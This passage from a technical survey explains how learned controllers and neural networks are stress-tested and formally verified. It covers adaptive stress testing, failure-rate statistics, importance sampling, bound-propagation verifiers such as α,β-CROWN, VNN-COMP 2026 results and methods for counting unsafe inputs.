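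The program doesn't need access to the simulator's state. In one version, a tree search only sets the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, and returns to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds. It can therefore test software that the developer supplies only in compiled form.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that is not a neural network. They ran 2,000 search iterations on each of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. The search found a near collision in 18 encounters, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

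In one of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond to the first alert. In others, pilots first did the opposite of the alert's instruction, which pilots do not normally do. The "most likely" failure is therefore only as realistic as the disturbance model.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search found, and it found them more efficiently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for use with ships.

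### Failures found in learned controllers

ARCH-COMP, an annual contest for tools that check control systems, includes a category for falsification. Each tool gets ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations per specification. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared the 2025 results with their own tool, in which a large language model proposes each scenario. The model receives the names of the inputs and outputs, the recent scores, and the moment each simulation came closest to a violation. To save money, they limited their tool to 100 simulations per run.

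Four of the specifications concern neural controllers. The table gives the number of runs that found a failure and the average number of simulations those runs needed.

| Specification | Best contest tool, FReaK | Random sampling | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural controller, NN | 10 of 10, after 2.0 | 10 of 10, after 38.6 | 1 of 10, after 97 |
| Neural controller, NNβ | 10 of 10, after 30.9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
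| Neural controller, NNx | 10 of 10, after 192.3 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, after 1.0 |
| Steam condenser with a recurrent network, SC | 10 of 10, after 45.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

FReaK uses simulations to learn a simpler, linear model of the system, then calculates which run of that model has the lowest score. It found a failure every time. On three of the four specifications, random sampling found none in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each, so a tester relying on it could easily have thought the controllers were safe. The language model ranked first on 14 of the 21 specifications in the full comparison, but on only one of these four. It may have missed some failures because its simulation limit was lower.

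A policy's training log can also guide the search, because it records many scenarios in which earlier versions failed. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the log to train a world model, a network that predicts step by step how a run will unfold. The tool predicts several runs of each candidate scenario, then simulates only the scenarios that seem most likely to cause a failure. Earlier tools of this kind predicted success or failure directly from the scenario.

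The experiments tested policies that park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright for 300 steps, and steer a car around a track from camera images. Each method could check up to 50 scenarios in the simulator per run, and the results are averages over ten runs. A failure counted only if the scenario was not already logged as failing.

| Policy | Failure rate of logged scenarios | Failures expected in 50 at that rate | Best earlier predictor | DreamTest |
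| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.7 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 3.3 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Track driving | 12.8% | 6.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

On the parking task, random sampling found an average of 0.5 failures, as did MDPFuzz, which mutates scenarios and runs every candidate in the simulator. On the driving task, the best earlier predictor found only slightly more failures than the failure rate alone would suggest, while DreamTest found nearly twice as many. DreamTest's lead on the humanoid was small enough to be due to chance.

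Outcomes logged during training can be out of date because the policy keeps changing. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged parking scenarios with the final policy, more than half of the recorded failures became successes, and some recorded successes became failures. An evaluation that uses the old labels can therefore credit a method with finding failures that no longer exist.

### A mistake or a hopeless scenario

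Some runs fail whatever the policy does, for example when the braking car starts 35 m from the obstacle at 22 m/s. Testers separate these runs from the policy's mistakes with a test oracle, any method of deciding whether the policy's behaviour was wrong.

One kind of oracle checks whether a failure was avoidable by running another policy in the same scenario. From 38.5 m at 16 m/s, the braking tree gets within 1.2 m of the obstacle, but a policy that brakes at once stops 17.2 m away. So the tree's failure was avoidable. If the second policy also fails, the result is inconclusive, because a third might succeed. In an unpredictable environment, the second policy might succeed by luck, so the tester has to repeat the comparison.

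Another kind compares the policy with itself. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method that makes a scenario easier and reports a mistake if the policy succeeds in the original but fails in the easier version, so the tester doesn't need to know the best plan. For example, the braking tree stays more than 5 m away when it starts from 38 m, but not when it starts from 38.5 m at the same speed. Any plan that works from 38 m would also work with an extra half metre, so the failure from 38.5 m was avoidable.

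This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks how the output should change when the input changes. It is meant for cases where a direct oracle doesn't exist or is hard to compute (*Gimitest*, 2026). It gives false alarms when the assumed relation is wrong. For example, a tester might add fog to a camera image and expect the same steering, but slowing down or steering differently may be correct in thick fog.

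Adaptive stress testing can compare two systems while searching for failures. Lee and colleagues run two simulators side by side, one with the new system and one with an older one. The reward is highest when the new system fails and the older one doesn't, which steers the search away from scenarios where both fail.

Before running tests, testers can also remove scenarios in which no policy could succeed. To test a policy that keeps a humanoid standing, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) took starting poses from runs in which another policy had stayed upright, which ensured that recovery was possible from every pose.

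### What a clean test says about the failure rate

To estimate how often a policy fails, the tester draws scenarios at random from a distribution that represents normal use. Suppose each run fails with probability p. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. This equals 5% when pN is about 3. If none of the N runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/N.

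| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

The 95% refers to the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above the bound, N runs with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. With one failure in N runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/N.

The runs must be independent draws from the chosen distribution, so a tester can't count runs from a guided search in N. The policy also has to stay fixed. If an engineer retrains it until it passes a set of 10,000 scenarios, those scenarios no longer give a fair estimate, and the engineer needs a new set.

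Finding a failure by random testing can take a very large number of runs. Uesato and colleagues trained a humanoid policy in fewer than 300,000 runs, and it fell about once in every 110,000. Even 300,000 random test runs would have about a 6.5% chance of showing no failure. They also compared 50 versions of the policy from different points in training. After 500,000 random test runs, 36 versions had never failed, so the test could not rank those 36.

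### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in normal use, then correcting the estimate for this. If scenario x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, each failure in x is weighted by p(x)/q(x).

Suppose it rains on 1% of trips, and a car fails on one rainy trip in 100 and never in dry weather. The true failure rate is one in 10,000. A tester who makes half of 1,000 simulated trips rainy expects 500 rainy trips and five failures. The tester weights each failure by the real share of rainy trips divided by the simulated share, 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, the true rate of one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 trips would usually show no failure.

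Testers rarely know in advance which scenarios are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the chance of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions, x. The final policy failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker, and gave the network the policy's stage of training as an additional input. Using earlier failures works only if the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one.

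To find a single failure, the search drew 1,000 starting conditions for a driving policy, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeated this until the policy failed.

To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions from normal use and kept each one with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted risk of failure from starting condition x. A starting condition with a predicted risk of 1% has a 10% chance of being kept, and one with a predicted risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance. They prove that this choice gives the least variable estimate when the predictions are exact.

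| Task | Random runs needed | Runs needed with the predictor | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give medians over five policies. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The saving is smaller in those rows because estimating the rate requires a fair sample of all the dangerous scenarios, not just one that leads to a failure. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

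### When a poor predictor hides failures

Suppose there is also fog on 1% of trips, and the car fails on one foggy trip in ten. The true failure rate is now 11 in 10,000. But the predictor rates fog as harmless, so the test includes it on only one trip in 10,000. In 1,000 simulated trips, the chance of no failure in fog is about 99%. The estimate is then usually around one in 10,000, which is one eleventh of the true rate.

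If a failure in fog does occur, it counts as 0.01/0.0001 = 100 failures, and the estimate jumps to more than 10%. Over many repetitions of the whole test, these rare jumps make the average correct. A tester who runs it once will probably get a low figure and see no sign of a problem. If the test never includes fog, the average is also wrong.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that a predictor trained on weaker policies usually overestimates the danger. Their humanoid predictor gives higher risks to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running ordinary random tests alongside and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for random tests to find.

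### Guarantees from samples

Conformal prediction uses a set of test runs to make a guarantee about the next run:

1. Run the policy in N scenarios drawn independently from the test distribution, and record the scores.
2. Choose the k-th lowest score as a threshold.
3. The next run from the same distribution will score below this threshold with probability at most k/(N + 1).

The guarantee holds because the next run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 runs. For example, suppose the lowest of 999 scores for the 5 m rule is 0.8. The next run then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of scoring below 0.8, which would mean that the gap falls below 5.8 m. The method needs no equations for the policy or the plant.

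This probability is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the tester might have drawn, and a particular set may be unusually lucky. For the set actually drawn, the tester can use the 3/N rule, which gives a weaker limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence.

Statistical model checking also estimates the probability that a run satisfies a specification, along with a limit on the error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, requires about 1.5/ε² runs for 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most ε above the observed one. A margin of one percentage point therefore takes 15,000 runs, and a margin of one in a million takes 1.5 trillion. For very rare failures, the 3/N rule requires far fewer runs, provided that none of them fails. Sampling single inputs uniformly, instead of whole runs, gives similar guarantees about the violation rate.

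All of these guarantees apply only to the test distribution. Tests on dry roads give no limit on the failure rate in snow. But if no scenario is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times as high. No such factor exists when an adversary can choose the same rare scenario every time, so a policy that fails once in a million random runs may fail in every run.

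## Proving that a network has no unsafe input in a region

A proof must cover every input in a region, including those that no attack or random test tried. In an open-loop check, the verifier must show that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output, or find an input that does.

Most verifiers reduce this problem to proving the sign of a single number. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the aim as showing that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. F can be any function built from basic operations such as addition, multiplication and ReLU. If a policy brakes or coasts depending on which action has the higher score, F could be the braking score minus the coasting score. If F is positive throughout the region, the policy never coasts there.

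The two-neuron network from the first section shows how each method works. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2,
h1 = max(0, z1), h2 = max(0, z2),
y = h1 + h2.

The specification is now that y is at most 2.5, so F = 2.5 − y. The largest possible y is 2, so the specification holds, but a verifier still has to prove it.

### Why the problem is hard

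Each hidden neuron is either on or off, so n neurons allow up to 2^n cases. With two neurons, a verifier can prove the specification by solving one linear program for each of the four cases. With 300 neurons, there could be about 2 × 10^90 cases.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. As with tree ensembles, translating the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a network shows why the problem is hard.

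Suppose a, b and c are 1 when the statements A, B and C are true and 0 when they are false. The clause "A or not B or C" becomes the neuron max(0, b − a − c), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

The network also accepts fractional inputs, which could satisfy the clauses without solving the puzzle. To rule them out, each variable gets two more neurons, which compute max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1). This is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, y2, is the sum of these values over all variables. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

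*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes 100 test networks built in much the same way. Half come from puzzles with a solution and half from puzzles without one, so the organisers know the right answers in advance.

### Splitting only when necessary

Many on/off cases never need checking. Reluplex, the SMT solver that Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, puts off splitting for as long as it can:

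1. Treat each neuron's input z and output h as separate variables, and ignore the rule h = max(0, z) for now.
2. Use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to find values that satisfy everything else, including the violation.
3. Choose a neuron whose h doesn't match its z, change one of them to fit, and adjust the other variables.
4. If the same neuron needs repairing too many times, split the problem into one case where it is on and another where it is off.

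Suppose the solver looks for an input with y = 2.6. It might start at (0, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.3, although both neurons should output 0 there. Moving to (1, 0.3) corrects the first neuron, because z1 is then 1.3. But z2 is 0.7, so h2 should be 0.7. Lowering h2 to 0.7 means raising h1 to 1.9 to keep y at 2.6, which makes the first neuron wrong again. After a few rounds, the solver splits on a neuron, treating its on and off cases separately. With both neurons on, for example, y is 2·x1, which can't reach 2.6. The other cases also fail, so no such input exists.

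Katz and several of the same researchers later replaced Reluplex with Marabou, which also tightens the bounds on each neuron during the search and can split the cases across several processors. A newer tool, NeuralSAT, uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on/off choices leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

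### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU neuron exactly. Suppose the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The program gives the neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, so the neuron is on. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, so it is off. The rest of the network is already linear. An optimiser can then maximise y, and for the example it returns exactly 2.

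Optimisers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2. At z = 0, choosing a = 0.5 allows h to be as large as 1, although the real neuron outputs 0. Over the whole range, the constraints become h ≤ 0.5·z + 1. Adding the two neurons gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This is above 2.5, so the optimiser must start fixing the values of a.

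The limits l and u strongly affect the search. With looser limits of −10 and 10 on z, the same calculation would give h ≤ 0.5·z + 5 and a bound of 11 on y. Most tools therefore tighten the limits before starting the search.

According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks. They also restrict the types of neuron a controller can use, because the constraints must describe each neuron exactly. They remain useful for smaller networks, often as one of several methods in a tool.

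### Bounds from intervals and straight lines

Bound propagation trades exactness for speed. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It doesn't account for both neurons having the same inputs, so it gives the loose bound of 4 from the first section and returns "unknown" for a limit of 2.5.

A linear relaxation keeps some of this information by placing each neuron between two straight lines. For a neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

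h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this is again h ≤ 0.5·z + 1. The lower line is h ≥ α·z, for any α from 0 to 1. If the neuron is always on or always off in the region, both lines equal its exact output.

CROWN, a widely used algorithm of this kind, works backwards from the output. At each neuron it substitutes one of the two lines, and it continues until only the network's inputs remain:

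y ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, so the bound improves from 4 to 3. When a neuron enters the formula with a negative weight, CROWN uses its lower line instead. The last step is easy because a linear formula reaches its maximum over a box at a corner.

The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the specification also requires y to be at least −1. With α = 1 for both neurons, the lower bound on y is 2·x1, which can be as low as −2, so the proof fails. With α = 0, the lower bound is 0 and the proof succeeds. In larger networks, the best slope differs from neuron to neuron, so a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by following the gradient of the bound. Every choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof remains sound wherever the adjustment stops.

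### Branch and bound

A bound of 3 still doesn't prove that y is at most 2.5. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. It can split on an undecided neuron, one that may be on or off in the region. Here it splits first on neuron 1:

| Case | Bound on y | Largest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 off | 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 undecided | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
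| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | x1 + x2 | 2 |

The method settles the first case immediately but not the second, so it splits the second on neuron 2, which gives the last two cases. All three final cases have a bound of 2, which completes the proof.

Splitting on a neuron also limits which inputs belong to each case. If both neurons are on, then x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Ordinary bound propagation ignores these conditions. In this case y = 2·x1, so it would give a lower bound of −2 over the whole box, although the two conditions together mean x1 can't be negative.

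β-CROWN includes the conditions by subtracting multiples of them:

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

This is true for any nonnegative β1 and β2, because both brackets are then at least 0. The lower bound is −2 when β1 = β2 = 0. With β1 = β2 = 1, everything on the right cancels and the bound is 0, which is exact. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the verifier optimises these multipliers together with the slopes. α,β-CROWN, the tool that combines all this, has won the competition in each of the last two years.

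A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the square at x1 = 0, the linear bound is about 1.33 for x1 between −1 and 0, and 2.67 for x1 between 0 and 1. Cutting the second strip at 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4 for its two halves, which also proves the specification with three cases. But with a limit of 2.01, the last strip would have to be about 0.01 wide, while splitting on neurons would still need three cases.

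Input splitting tends to work best when a network has few inputs, and neuron splitting when it has many. The tool PyRAT chooses between them on this basis, while CORA uses both at once.

The cases are independent, so a graphics processor can work on many at once. Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands simultaneously. The tool can also discard the part of a case that it has already shown to be safe. In a report included by Kaulen and colleagues, the tool's developers say this can cut running time by more than half when they check neural networks used in stability proofs.

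### The aircraft collision networks

The best-known test set in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, to replace a very large table of advice. The five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

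Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex in 2017. One is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another is that the network must repeat its last advice or report "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are far apart in altitude and that advice was a weak left turn. Reluplex found an input that violates the second property. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

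The competition now applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. In 2026 each task had a time limit of 116 seconds.

| Tool | Shown to hold | Counterexample found | Not solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 3 |
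| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 94 |

PyRAT proved most of the true properties in one or two seconds each, and α,β-CROWN usually found counterexamples in under half a second. One of the hardest proofs took both tools about 13 seconds. These times exclude several seconds of start-up. The tools ran on a graphics processor, so the improvement since 2017 comes partly from faster hardware.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It solved about half the tasks, which suggests that branch and bound adds a lot even on these small networks. The properties concern single pieces of advice, so proving them does not show that the aircraft stay apart, which is a closed-loop question.

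### How far current tools reach

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them, Vibecheck 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months by directing an AI coding agent.

These percentages slightly overstate the tools' performance. Nearly a third of the tasks come from one set of sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each. Without that set, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. Its developers also proposed seven of the 24 sets, so they may have known those problems better than their competitors did.

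| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
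| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task for the largest network in the table, while PyRAT solved only a tenth of the tasks for the smallest. On the traffic sign tasks, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties, so nine of the tasks remain unresolved.

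Timeouts are still common on networks trained to resist small changes. In one experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks on six such networks, and it timed out on 2,994. The competition used 60 tasks from this experiment, 36 of which had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and no other tool solved more than 33.

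### What makes a network difficult to verify

The number of inputs limits how many on/off patterns can occur. With two inputs, a single layer of 300 neurons divides the plane along 300 lines into at most 45,151 pieces, each with its own pattern. With five inputs the limit is about 20 billion patterns, and with 300 or more it is 2^300. This helps explain why lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs were so easy to verify. A control policy that reads only a few measurements has the same advantage.

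For some checks, a policy that reads camera images can be verified together with an image generator, so that the inputs are a few numbers instead of pixels. In the taxiing task, the tested network consists of an image generator followed by the aircraft's controller. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scenery. Nine tools solved all 60 tasks. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

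The size of the region also has a large effect on how hard the proof is. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, both neurons in the running example are always on, so the network is the linear formula y = 2·x1 and no splitting is necessary. Another competition set tests whether image classifiers withstand tiny camera movements, of about a hundredth of a millimetre in one example. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 tasks, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. A robot's camera moves much further, so proofs about such small regions give little assurance of safety in use.

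How hard a property is to prove over a region depends more on how many neurons are undecided there than on the total number of neurons. For example, a tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more neurons are undecided but the network still computes the same function. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it holds. On a set of 120 tasks that mixes original and rewritten networks, PyRAT solved 94, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them.

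Training can make a network easier to verify, but often makes it less accurate. The 60,000-task experiment included four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Each pixel was allowed to change by up to 2 or up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

| Allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 14.3% |
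| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 1.3% |

The verifier timed out less often on the larger region, probably because training a network to withstand larger changes also makes its bounds tighter. Some of the difference comes from misclassified images, which are already counterexamples and leave the verifier nothing to prove. Without those images, the timeout rates for the standard network are about 7.9% for the smaller region and 2.3% for the larger one, so most of the difference remains. The wide network trained for the smaller change was only two percentage points more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier timed out on it more than twice as often.

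### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can have bugs even when the mathematics behind it is sound. The competition counts an answer as wrong if another tool disproves it, or if it is a reported violation without a valid counterexample. In the main part of the 2026 competition, Agate had 955 wrong answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

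The organisers can detect a false report that a property holds only if someone finds a counterexample. One benchmark set tests for such errors by hiding counterexamples where gradient attacks rarely find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples, but its only wrong answer was also on this set. NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight wrong answers.

Other sets can't expose such errors. The proposers of one set of 200 tasks on image transformers removed most of the tasks in which an attack succeeded. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but a faulty tool that always answered "holds" would have scored the same. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this set may not reveal unsound tools.

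Some properties are counted as solved without being proved. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. It earned points for 204 such answers, although its developer says they are not sound. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Two tools can give opposite results for the same property and both be scored as correct. In a set of 50 tasks on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN earned points for showing that 34 properties hold, while PyRAT earned points for 17 counterexamples. These total 51, so at least one property counted as both true and false. The scoring rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the specification only within a small tolerance for rounding errors.

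### A controller for a gliding drone

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) starts from an engineering problem, whereas most competition tasks supply a network and a specification that a verifier can read. It studies centimetre-sized drones that drift on the wind like the winged seeds of *Alsomitra macrocarpa*, a tropical climbing plant, and might one day monitor weather or pollution. A neural network steers the drone to keep it close to a chosen path.

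The researchers developed a training method to make the controller more robust, then wrote the verification problem for CORA and for Vehicle, a language for stating properties of neural networks. The training produced limited improvements in the controller's performance and robustness. Both tools had systematic limitations, and the complexity of the drone's motion restricted how much of its behaviour the researchers could check.

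Kessler and colleagues conclude that their system differs substantially from the problems in existing competitions. A tool that scores well on those problems may therefore not do as well on a new controller. They think a combination of tools could eventually verify such drones if developers overcome the limitations.

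## Mapping, counting and repairing a network's unsafe inputs

The verifiers in the previous section stop at the first counterexample. An engineer who wants to repair a policy, or to know where not to trust it, needs to find the other unsafe inputs. Scanning a decision tree's leaves finds them all. Finding them all is also possible for a ReLU network, but usually much harder.

Suppose the two-neuron network must keep y at most 1. In each triangle y is a linear formula, so the unsafe part is a polygon:

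| Triangle | Output y | Unsafe part | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 2·x1 | x1 above 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Top | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 above 1 | 0.25 |
| Bottom | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 above 1 | 0.25 |
| Left | 0 | None | 0 |

The unsafe area is 1.25 out of 4, a violation rate of 31.25%.

The calculation is the same as for a tree, except that a program first has to find the network's linear regions. It can start at one input, find which neurons are active there, and cross each of that region's edges into the neighboring region.

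In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) timed an exact method on a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons that assigns a car to one of four parking areas. Mapping the inputs for one area took 53 minutes on average and produced about 13 polygons. Two layers of ten neurons can divide the plane into at most 3,136 regions, so a more efficient program could probably finish much sooner. For larger networks, the obstacle is the exponential growth in the number of regions.

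### Counting the violations

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define counting violations as a separate problem. Given a network, a set of inputs and a description of a violation, the task is to count the inputs in the set that are violations. A continuous set contains infinitely many inputs, so they round each input to a fixed number of decimals. The violation rate is the count divided by the total number of inputs. In their small example, 8,951 of 10,201 inputs are violations, a rate of 87.7%.

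Counting a network's violations is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are each quick to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and most computer scientists believe it is much harder. The proof again translates the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a network. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violation, so a fast way to count violations would also be a fast way to count the puzzle's solutions.

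Their exact algorithm starts with a box that covers the whole domain:

1. Ask a verifier whether the box contains an unsafe input. If it doesn't, the box is safe.
2. Otherwise, ask whether it contains a safe input. If it doesn't, count the whole box as unsafe.
3. If it contains both, cut it in half and repeat the procedure for each half.

In the two-neuron network, a cut at x1 = 0 settles the left half, because y never exceeds 1 there. With a few more cuts, the algorithm establishes that y exceeds 1 wherever x1 is above 0.5. This leaves two squares with sides of 0.5, each crossed by a diagonal boundary that no finite set of boxes can match exactly. When the algorithm cuts these squares into quarters, the unsettled area halves but the number of unsettled squares doubles.

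Halving the width of the boxes along the boundary multiplies their number by roughly 2^(k−1) for k inputs, which is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 512 for ten. In the experiments, exact counting took 3.3 to 3.9 hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. It had not finished after 24 hours for similar networks with five or ten inputs, or for any of the ACAS Xu networks tested.

### An approximate count

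CountingProVe, the approximate method from the same paper, avoids examining most of the domain. It samples some violations, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats these steps until the remaining box is small enough for a fast exact count, then scales the count up to the whole domain and reduces it slightly. The method runs this whole procedure 350 times and reports the lowest result as a lower bound on the violation rate. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

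| Network | Exact rate | Interval from CountingProVe | Time for the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two inputs | 20.78% | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
| Five inputs, network 09 | Not finished | 8.42% to 13.2% | 2 hours |
| Five inputs, network 95 | Not finished | 91.73% to 96.23% | 2 hours |
| ACAS Xu, network 2.1 | Not finished | 0.45% to 5.01% | 4.1 hours |
| ACAS Xu, network 2.7 | Not finished | 2.35% to 5.22% | 4 hours |

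Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for these intervals, where the uncertainty comes from the method's own random choices. Each end of an interval has up to a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so the guarantee that both are right is closer to 98.4%.

Simple random sampling can estimate the rate much faster. In a later experiment by the same group, testing a million random inputs to ACAS Xu network 2.1 took 0.6 seconds and gave a violation rate of 0.75%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate is between about 0.59% and 0.91% with 99% confidence. CountingProVe took four hours to produce a much wider interval.

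### Mapping safe boxes by sampling

A violation rate doesn't show where the unsafe inputs are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, which replaces the verifier in the exact algorithm with random sampling. It draws 3,500 inputs from a box and labels the box safe if they are all safe, or unsafe if they are all unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

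The guarantee is that, with probability at least 99.9%, no box labelled safe has more than 0.5% of its volume unsafe. A box with a larger unsafe share would pass the test less than once in 40 million attempts, so the guarantee can cover about 10,000 boxes at once. If someone remade the map many times with new random samples, at most about one map in 1,000 would contain a box that breaks the 0.5% limit. A box labelled safe may still contain some unsafe inputs.

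| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes found | Share of domain covered | Safe share by another method | Time for ε-ProVe |
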